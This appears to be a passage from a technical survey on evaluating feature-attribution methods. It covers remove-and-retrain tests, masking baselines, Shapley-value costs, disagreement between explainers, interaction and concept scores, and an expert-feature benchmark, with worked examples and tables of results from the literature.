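These comparisons all remove features and measure how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the output might fall simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a bad attribution, so they relied on axioms instead.

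In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so the first network failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

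Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), is based on this result. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better because it means the method found pixels whose information the new network couldn't recover from the rest of the image. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs and compared the results with those from removing random pixels.

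Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters using an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the useless features first, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

On the photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did worse than random removal at every level, and SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

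ROAR may favour that pattern whether or not the map is faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using a model to choose which pixels to remove. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed random pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so scattered gaps do little harm. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Gradient maps may therefore score poorly partly because they are speckled, and a good score doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

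### Recursive ROAR on text

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text by replacing words with the mask token. Deleting the words would have changed the text's length, which can itself be a clue to its label.

Redundancy causes problems for this test too. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to tell that the review is positive. If the original model relied only on "great", a faithful attribution might highlight only that word, yet the retrained model would still do well and the attribution would look unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues therefore made the test recursive. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, compute new attributions with the retrained model, and mask another 10%. If the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful method will now highlight it.

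They summarise each result as the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the attribution method. A score of 0 means that the method is no better than random, and 100 would mean that the first step removed everything useful. They tested eight datasets with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, and with the transformer RoBERTa. A selection of the results:

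| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences (SST) | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Full reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated Gradients does best on the film reviews, but it does worse than random masking on sentence pairs with the LSTM and on the artificial stories with RoBERTa. The RoBERTa figure is very uncertain. Integrated Gradients also needs about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has to be measured for each combination of model and task.

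The basic gradient methods were consistently no better than random on photographs but usually beat it on text. These results don't establish that gradients suit text better, because the two tests differed in more than the type of data. The image test, unlike the text test, was not recursive, and on one set of medical records the plain gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version. The text gradient was also an unsigned norm, whereas the basic image scores kept their signs. When Hooker and colleagues squared the image scores, they did slightly better than random.

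The text test has its own flaw. Masking can reveal the correct label, because the attributions explain that label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

### Training on inputs with gaps

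Retraining also means testing new networks instead of the one whose output needed explaining. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls, we know that replacing the features caused the drop. They think the real problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words and explains each answer by swapping the word for the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. That output depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights.

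Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed the same random words each time and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was closer to the model's training data. The two best methods were replacing the words with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and deleting the words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text. That loss may be a poor measure of how far the text is from the training data, because a fluent replacement can change the meaning and so the right answer.

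To fix this, Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each text with the same label and between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing them. Many explanations then scored worse on tests that remove or keep the top words. Hase and colleagues infer that ordinary models make these tests too easy, since strange inputs can push their confidence to an extreme. Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single explanation of the model that people will use.

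Many large language models have no mask token, so there is less agreement on what should replace a removed token. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces important tokens with whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting text to replacing it with other text, and finds that faithfulness scores depend on the choice. The replacement text can carry some of the information the test was supposed to remove, which makes an attribution look less faithful than it is.

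*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* weakens tokens in proportion to their scores instead of removing them completely. An attribution method can look good on such a test only because its scores leave more of the input intact, so the paper rescales the scores to make every method keep the same expected amount of information.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) include masking in pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which mask tokens replace anything from none to all of the words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. On benchmarks, it scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The method must be used from the start of training, so it can't provide a familiar baseline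 for an existing language model.

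## The number of input features

Each time a method hides a word or part of an image, it has to run the model again, so the compute needed to remove features depends on how many there are. That number varies widely between inputs and with how an input is divided. For example, a vision transformer divides a photograph into small squares called patches, which are far fewer than its pixels.

| Input | Features | Possible subsets |
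|---|---|---|
| Defendant's record in a crime-risk dataset | 7 | 128 |
| Short film review | 20 tokens | 1,048,576 |
| Photograph, in patches | 196 | about 10⁵⁹ |
| News article | 760 words | about 10²²⁹ |
| Three seconds of speech | 48,000 sound samples | about 10¹⁴⁴⁴⁹ |
| Photograph, in pixels | 50,176 | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ |

Text doesn't always have fewer features than images. The photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel counts as one feature, while a long prompt to a language model can have many thousands of tokens. When the photograph is divided into patches, it has fewer features than a news article has words.

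Some methods need more computation when there are more features. With a fixed number of model runs, having more features also makes each score noisier. Readers also have more scores to take in, although this matters less for pixels, since a viewer can see a highlighted beak without reading individual pixel scores.

### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of the features. That takes 1,024 runs for 10 words and 1,048,576 for 20. At 100 runs a second, 20 words would take about three hours and 30 words about four months. The plain gradient needs only one backward pass, however many words there are.

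Kernel SHAP, a popular way to approximate Shapley values, fits a linear model to the outputs for random subsets of the features, much as LIME does. If it used every possible subset, the linear model's weights would equal the exact Shapley values. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes a refinement called paired sampling, which draws each subset together with its complement so that every feature appears equally often.

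A regression with one unknown per feature needs at least about as many subsets as features. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, show what happens when it has fewer. They computed ten Kernel SHAP explanations of each input, drawing new subsets every time, and measured the average distance between the ten:

| Dataset | Features | 25 subsets | 50 subsets | 100 subsets |
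|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean (table) | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ionosphere (table) | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.16 |
| AG News (text) | 43 words on average | 64,800 | 334,000 | 6,390,000 |

The scores in the cells with huge numbers are meaningless. On the news texts, the distance fell to 1.7 with 150 subsets and 0.95 with 300. Those texts probably needed more than 100 subsets because some are much longer than average. LIME didn't break down this way, presumably because the penalty in its formula rules out enormous weights. Captum, a widely used attribution library, used 25 subsets by default for Kernel SHAP, which is too few for a table with 30 columns, let alone a paragraph of text.

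Sampling can find strong effects among many features even when the weaker scores are unreliable. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures how 100 adjectives affect the answers of five language models. It tests 200 subsets of the adjectives on each of 285 questions, which takes 57,000 runs per model. The follow-up experiments bring the total to about 1.4 million runs. This was enough to identify the most influential adjectives, but the scores in the middle of the ranking were noisier.

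### Grouping features

The other way to reduce the computation is to score larger units. LIME does this with superpixels, and software can group tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of dividing an input of 200 tokens into 8 features, which reduces the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

But grouping also changes the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains all three words of "would watch again", and 0 otherwise. If each word is a separate feature, each gets a Shapley value of ⅓. If the software treats "watch again" as one feature, that phrase and "would" each get ½. The score for "would" rises from ⅓ to ½, although the model and the review are the same.

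Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, avoid choosing a single size of group for a picture. Their method works on a tree of regions:

1. Treat every pixel as a region.
2. Merge the two neighbouring regions that together have the lowest value of (colour range)² × area × √perimeter. This favours small, compact regions of similar colour.
3. Repeat until one region covers the whole picture. The record of merges forms a tree.
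4. Start again from the top of the tree and split the picture into its two largest branches. Score each branch by the average effect of revealing it, once with the other branch hidden and once with it visible.
5. Split the region with the highest total score, and continue until the budget of model runs is used up.
6. Divide each remaining region's score equally among its pixels.

The calculation in step 4 is called the Owen approximation. It needs fewer runs because it handles distant parts of the picture only as whole blocks. A full tree with five levels of splits has 32 regions and needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 runs. Exact Shapley values for 32 regions would need more than four billion.

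Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with a grid that halves the picture along straight lines, using the same formula. They tested classifiers, an object detector and a system that finds defects in products. The tree outperformed the grid on measures based on object outlines and on changes in the model's output. With only 100 runs, it beat most of the competing methods. Twenty people also ranked four maps of each photograph by how well each one helped them understand the prediction. With 1,000 runs for each method, the tree's map came first in 51% of the rankings and the grid's in 6%.

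The software builds the tree from the picture's colours before it runs the model, though, so the clean outlines in the finished map don't show that the model uses those outlines. The method may also never split a region if one half strongly supports the label and the other half strongly opposes it, because their sum may be near zero.

### Single scores and groups

More runs remove sampling noise, but they can't remove the error that comes from describing a combination of features with separate scores. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, analyse this error mathematically. For any set S of features, they define the deletion error as

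| (drop in the output when S is removed) − (sum of the scores in S) |

and add it up over every possible S.

If a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, removing either feature, or both, lowers the output by 1. To match these drops, the features' scores a and b would have to satisfy a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1, which is impossible. Any choice of scores has a total error of at least 1. A single score of 1 for the pair has no error if removing either feature counts as removing the pair.

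You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for products of 2 to 20 features and found that it grew roughly exponentially, a trend they conjecture continues. But the number of subsets also grows exponentially. Their fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 for 20 features, spread over 1,048,576 subsets, which is an average of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two features. The theory shows that separate scores can't fully describe features that act together, even when there are only two, but it doesn't show that a typical deletion test gets worse as the number of features grows. You et al. also prove that scoring the right groups of features can reduce the error to zero, and that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups.

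Finding the right groups is the hard part. The Sum-of-Parts model learns them during training. It forms up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the patches or tokens, runs an existing classifier on each group alone, and adds up the weighted outputs. The weights then show exactly how the groups produced the answer, but the model is less accurate than the original classifier. On ImageNet photographs, its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original. This was still clearly better than the 30.6% of the best competing model with group-based explanations. On a reading-comprehension dataset, its error rate was 36.6%, compared with 31.8% for the original, and was no better than the best competitor's.

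Another approach keeps the individual features and adds scores for combinations. The number of features is again the difficulty, since 20 words form 190 pairs, while 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods for scoring combinations become impractical at around 20 features. Its own method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that the important combinations can be identified from the outputs. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the pair "never fails", whereas single-feature methods give each of the two words a separate positive score.

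SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this number by a factor of ten. When a large combination of features matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too, and decision trees are good at learning such patterns. The researchers tested the method by masking random words in film reviews of 256 to 512 words and predicting the model's output from the scores. With more runs, predictions from single-word scores stopped improving, while those from ProxySPEX kept getting better. The results were similar for a model that matches pictures with captions, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as features. The plateau suggests that the remaining error in the single-feature predictions came from interactions rather than too few samples. But random masking hides about half of a review, so many of the tested inputs would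 not be recognisable as reviews.

### Agreement by chance

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at only the top 5 to 10 features. Twenty-two of them almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The study then measured the disagreement between six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Its simplest measure, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. This fraction depends heavily on the number of features. If two rankings of n features are random, each feature in one top k has a k/n chance of being in the other. For k = 5, random rankings share on average 0.71 of their top features when n is 7, but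 0.25 when n is 20.

Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has 7 features about criminal defendants and German Credit has 20 about loan applicants. The text came from AG News, where Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average length. These are the values that random scores would produce for five of their measures, if positive and negative signs are equally likely:

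| Measure | COMPAS, top 5 of 7 | AG News, top 11 of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement (same feature and sign) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement (same feature and position) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Pairwise rank agreement (same order within a pair) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 |

On COMPAS, the methods scored highest on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement, which are also the two measures that are highest by chance. On AG News, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Even 0.1 would be more than four times the chance level, though Krishna and colleagues call this severe disagreement. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on AG News, which is well above chance for that dataset but would be below chance on COMPAS.

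They suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features increases, since it was stronger for German Credit than for COMPAS and for text than for tables. Part of this pattern arises because methods agree less often by chance when there are more features. Even when they compared the same percentage of features in both tables, the chance level of rank agreement was 0.14 for COMPAS, with 7 features, and 0.05 for German Credit, with 20. Rank correlation is a fairer measure because its chance level is zero for any number of features. On the news texts, it was between 0.4 and 0.6 for LIME paired with other methods and between 0.2 and 0.4 for Kernel SHAP paired with other methods. On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants, although correlations over only 7 features vary widely by chance.

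The image results seem contradictory because the methods scored different kinds of features. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored superpixels, which came from the object outlines supplied with the PASCAL VOC photographs. Their feature agreement was 0.95 and their rank correlation was 0.90. The four gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

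We can't tell from these numbers whether methods agree more on images than on text. The object outlines usually divide a photograph into only a few regions, so high feature agreement is easy to reach. With four regions, two random rankings would share, on average, three quarters of their top three features. The high rank correlation is better evidence of agreement, but LIME and Kernel SHAP are closely related methods. The pixel result involves different methods as well as more features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on COMPAS, which has only 7 features, so the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation.

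Müller and colleagues found further reason to doubt that the number of features has a simple effect. For each of many trained models, they ranked ten pairs of attribution methods from most to least similar, then checked whether the rankings matched across models. When they compared the methods by their top features, the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.67 on the text dataset AG News and between 0.63 and 0.66 on three tables with 16 to 34 features. So which methods disagreed was no less predictable on text than on small tables, though these correlations don't measure how much the methods disagreed.

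People have few good ways to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Many chose by the method's reputation or their own intuition. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. The study used COMPAS because its 7 features made the explanations easy to understand, so we can't infer from it how people would handle conflicting saliency maps of a long article.

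### Speech and the size of the unit

Speech combines the difficulties of images and text. A recording consists of tens of thousands of numbers, like a picture, but its meaning may depend on a single word. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested whether attributions for speech are consistent. They trained nine copies of the speech model wav2vec2 with different random seeds for each of three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and working out the intent of a spoken command. The copies were at least 99% accurate on average.

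For each recording, they compared the top 20% of features between each pair of copies. Random scores would agree on about 20% of these. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and feature ablation, a form of occlusion. Agreement was mostly below 60% with features at full resolution, or in 10-millisecond slices for the methods that hide parts of the sound. LIME was often barely above chance. The highest median was about 70%, for Integrated Gradients on the gender task, when it scored the model's internal embeddings of the sound.

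Combining the scores within each word to smooth out the noise didn't help. Even for spoken commands, where the words should matter most, agreement stayed below 60%. Hiding a whole word at a time and measuring the effect gave much higher agreement on commands, particularly for recognising the requested action and the object it concerned. It did not make the methods consistently reliable for gender or speaker identity, where the clues are spread over the whole recording.

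The difference between the two ways of scoring a word also applies to other data, such as audio. Hiding 10 milliseconds of the spoken word "kitchen" barely changes the output, because the rest of the word is still recognisable. Each slice therefore gets a small, noisy score, and averaging those scores can't recover the effect of losing the word. Hiding the whole word measures that effect directly.

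Low agreement between copies doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong. Shen and colleagues assume that equally accurate copies of a model rely on similar features. But Müller and colleagues found large differences between the explanations of models that differed only in their random starting weights, and they interpret these as different ways of solving the same task. If the speech models also learned to rely on different features, a faithful method should give different maps. High agreement doesn't prove that a method is faithful either, because it can be consistently wrong.

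### Long texts

A 20-word review has few enough features that a reader can look at every score and a computer can mask each word in turn. A long article has neither advantage. The top 10 features make up half of a 20-word review but only 1.3% of a 760-word article. Two random lists of 10 words from that article would share 0.13 words on average. A long chain of reasoning from a language model adds to the problem, because each generated token is another output to explain.

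Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, studied summaries of articles from two collections, whose articles averaged 431 and 760 words. They merged token scores into sentence scores and found that four methods, one using the model's attention weights, disagreed substantially. They then grouped each article's sentences into segments by meaning, had the model summarise each segment separately, and explained those summaries. Disagreement fell significantly, but a segment has fewer sentences than an article, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Each explanation also concerned a new, shorter summary, so segmenting the articles did not resolve the disagreement about the original summary.

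Using larger units of text can reduce the number of features. Kang and colleagues used sentences as features for questions about Wikipedia articles. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX identified the three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses still larger units, dividing the risk sections of companies' annual reports by heading. These sections average 13.5 pages but have only about five headings. With five, computing exact Shapley values takes 2⁵ = 32 evaluations.

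Text thus keeps its advantage of having few features only if the scores are less detailed. A score for one of those headings covers almost three pages, so an analyst can't see from it which sentence raised the risk. Some methods for language models therefore score paragraphs first and then divide them into sentences and words, much as ShapBPT works from coarse to fine on images.

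## Features with visible meaning and features that depend on context

Dividing a photograph into regions reduces the number of scores, but it also makes each score easier to understand, because people recognise a beak and not a pixel. So heatmaps might suit images for a reason that has nothing to do with how many features there are. The argument runs as follows:

1. A heatmap helps only if the reader can recognise what the highlighted features mean.
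2. Image features are tangible, which means that a person can recognise each one by itself.
3. Language features are abstract, or get their meaning from the words around them.
4. Heatmaps therefore explain image models better than they explain language models.

Attribution scores are only as interpretable as the features they score, as Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) write in *The FIX Benchmark*. A table column called "x12" may predict well, but readers can't interpret a high score for it unless they know what the column measures. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) lists "readable" and "meaningful" as separate properties, so a feature with a plain name may still not be meaningful.

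Premises 2 and 3 are each about half true. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) group images and text as the types of data where heatmaps are intuitive, and contrast them with time series and biological sequences rather than with each other.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

A single pixel has no visible meaning on its own, so premise 2 can hold only if the feature is a region, even when the method scores individual pixels.

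A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so an explanation can be incomplete even when the highlighted region is recognisable. Longo and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a photograph as "young adult" while the heatmap highlights the person's teeth. The model may have used the whiteness of the teeth or the person's smile, which are both in the same place.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reports a user study with synthetic animals in which this problem arose. The animals' colour helped to predict the label, but the shape of their blocks did not. Both are properties of the same body, so highlighting regions is a poor way to separate them. Counterfactuals, which are copies of a picture altered to change the model's output, were more helpful for finding the strongest bias.

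Some visual evidence is no more tangible than a grammatical rule. A texture can cover a whole animal, so a map that correctly highlights the animal doesn't reveal that its outline was irrelevant. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, and that ratio isn't located in any one region. A heartbeat trace is a picture too, and anyone can see which bump is red, but most people don't know what the bump means. (How people rate heatmaps over such traces comes up in a later section.)

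Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared obvious and subtle evidence in images of the same size. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial clue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They confirmed that each model relied on its clue by adding the clue to other images and counting how often the prediction switched to that class.

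The heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes fairly well. On the hand X-rays, maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had an average similarity of between 0.65 and 0.67 with a map that highlighted only the tag. Two unrelated images score close to 0 on this scale. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

That supports premise 1 but counts against premise 2, since the blurred images were still images. When a model did not rely on the tag, its maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.56 to the map of the tag alone, so a map can highlight an easily recognised feature whether or not the model uses it.

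### Words and their neighbours

Unlike a pixel, a word means something on its own. "Dull", for example, is a criticism in almost any film review. But some words depend on context more than others. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) cites psychological research in which concrete words were easier to interpret than abstract ones and relied less on context. Premise 3 therefore fits an abstract word like "justice" better than a concrete word like "chair".

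Even a concrete word's role can depend on its sentence. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reproduces an example in which a model is given "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and asked where Sandra is. "Garden" is a concrete word, but only its second occurrence gives Sandra's location.

In other cases, no word carries the evidence at all:

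- Negation: "not" has no sentiment until it meets another word.
- Entailment: "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running" because of a relation between two words in different sentences.
- Irony: "Great, another delay" is a complaint, and a reader knows this partly from experience of delays, which isn't in the text.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the colouring of neighbouring words in a heatmap significantly changed how important people thought a word was. They question whether heatmaps for text should keep scoring individual words.

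Sorting examples by type of evidence works better than sorting them by type of data:

| | Evidence in one recognisable place | Evidence in a relation or a diffuse property |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A watermark on photographs of horses | A blurred background, or the heart's width relative to the chest |
| Text | "Posting" in a message header | "Not bad", or irony |

A heatmap can work well for both examples in the middle column but works poorly for everything in the right-hand column. The argument in favour of images is that more of their evidence belongs in the middle column. That may be true of photographs of birds and dogs, but it is much less obvious for medical scans.

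### "Not bad" as a two-word game

The problem with "not bad" is easy to work out exactly. Suppose a sentiment model gives these outputs, where positive numbers mean praise:

| Words shown | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 |

With two words there are only two orders in which to add them, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes:

φ(not) = ½ [(−0.2 − 0) + (0.4 − (−0.8))] = +0.5

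φ(bad) = ½ [(−0.8 − 0) + (0.4 − (−0.2))] = −0.1

The scores add up to 0.4, as they should. A heatmap would show "not" as clearly positive and "bad" as almost neutral, though the model treats each word alone as negative. The missing piece is the interaction, which is the part of the output that neither word produces alone:

0.4 − (−0.2) − (−0.8) + 0 = +1.4

The interaction between the two words is 1.4, which is larger than any of the four outputs. Each word's Shapley value is its individual effect plus half of this interaction, which gives −0.2 + 0.7 = +0.5 for one word and −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1 for the other.

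Nobody can recover the halves from the heatmap once they are mixed in. A second model could give +0.5 for "not", −0.1 for "bad" and +0.4 for both. This model just adds up its words, with no interaction, yet its Shapley values are identical to the first model's. The two heatmaps would look the same, although the first model gives "bad" alone a strongly negative score and the second gives it a score just below zero.

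Changing the method doesn't help. Occlusion gives "not" a score of +1.2 and "bad" a score of +0.6, because removing either word lowers the output. This makes "bad" look positive, and the scores add up to 1.8 instead of 0.4. Each score correctly measures something about the model, but a heatmap with one colour per word can't show that the words work together.

### Scoring combinations

The obvious fix is to report the interaction separately. The explanation of "not bad" then has three numbers: −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and +1.4 for the pair. These add up to 0.4 and distinguish the model from the simpler one.

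Sarpong and Commey think the main problem with scoring tokens is that it ignores sentence structure, and they name three groups of methods that address this. Interaction methods, such as SPEX, score pairs or larger sets of tokens. Hierarchical methods score words, then phrases, then clauses, and show the scores as a tree. In the tree for "not bad", the two words would score −0.2 and −0.8, and the phrase would score +0.4. Contextual decomposition scores phrases by splitting each layer's activations into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from everything else.

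These methods need more computation, and not only because there are so many possible combinations. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Hessians, a version of Integrated Gradients for pairs of features, as needing on the order of K² passes through the network, where Integrated Gradients needs K. With K = 50 steps along the path, that is roughly 2,500 passes instead of 50.

The evidence for interaction scores, such as the ProxySPEX results, mostly measures how well they predict a model's output, which doesn't show whether people understand the explanations better. A reader can easily understand one scored pair of words, but forty scored pairs in a paragraph may be harder to follow than the misleading heatmap they replaced. Scores for combinations of words also can't fully explain the irony in "Great, another delay" if the model relies on what it learned about delays during training.

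### Scoring concepts

Concept-based methods change the question from where the evidence is to what it is. Longo and colleagues suggest that "the shape of whiskers" tells most people more about how a model separates cats from dogs than a map of isolated pixels does. The best-known method of this kind is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It works as follows:

1. Someone chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects images that contain it and images that don't.
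2. The model processes both sets, and software records the activations h in one of its hidden layers.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector v, which points from "no stripes" towards "stripes".
4. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", software computes the slope of the class score in that direction, S = ∇f(h) · v.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive.

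If moving towards "stripes" raises the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The method doesn't need pixels, so it could also test a language model for irony, given a set of ironic sentences and a set of literal ones. But the TCAV score describes a whole class and doesn't locate the concept in any particular input. Longo and colleagues describe concept relevance propagation, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to find the concepts a model has learned and match them to individual inputs.

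Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV alongside the heatmaps. A model had to sort the hand X-rays by the patient's stage of development. The researchers used two kinds of concepts: the artificial clues, and the joints and bones that doctors examine, which a radiologist marked. When they tested for the clues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but did poorly with the blur. Its scores for the medical concepts did not show that the model relied on something else, so somebody has to suspect a clue before TCAV can detect it.

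They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the design concerned knowledge: one group heard about possible spurious clues and the other did not. These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on such a clue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about clues | Told about clues |
|---|---|---|
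| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the bad model only when they had TCAV and knew what to look for. This gives TCAV an advantage over the heatmap, but a modest one, because people with the same tool and knowledge gave a sound classifier a median rating of only 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about heatmaps. It measured how well explanations could separate models that relied on a spurious clue from models that did not. Heatmaps did very well, even on images that didn't contain the clue and came from unrelated classes, but they showed no obvious sign that a person could use. The two results are compatible, because a map can contain information about the model that nobody can see in it. The argument about tangibility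 depends on what people can see.

### Units that experts recognise

What counts as recognisable depends on the reader. Surgeons talk about organs, and radiologists about anatomical structures. Jin and colleagues worked with specialists to measure how well groups of pixels, words or time points match the units that experts use. Their benchmark, FIX (features interpretable to experts), has six datasets:

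- Images: maps of matter in the universe, chest X-rays and views from gallbladder operations
- Text: Wikipedia editors' messages rated for politeness, and Reddit comments labelled by emotion
- Time series: simulated light from exploding stars and other astronomical objects

The score has two layers of averaging. For each pixel or word i, take all the proposed groups that contain it and average how well they match an expert unit. Then average over all d pixels or words:

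FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ (average match of the groups that contain i)

A pixel or word that belongs to no group counts as zero. For the X-rays and operations, the match is the overlap between the group and the best-fitting organ, divided by the total area that the two cover together. Experts marked the organs in the surgery pictures, while another model outlined the structures in the X-rays. Some of the results:

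| How the picture is divided | Chest X-ray | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Square patches | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Superpixels (Quickshift) | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Regions from a large segmentation model (SAM) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Groups based on interactions (Archipelago) | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Groups based on learned concepts (CRAFT) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Whole picture as one group | 0.22 | 0.46 |

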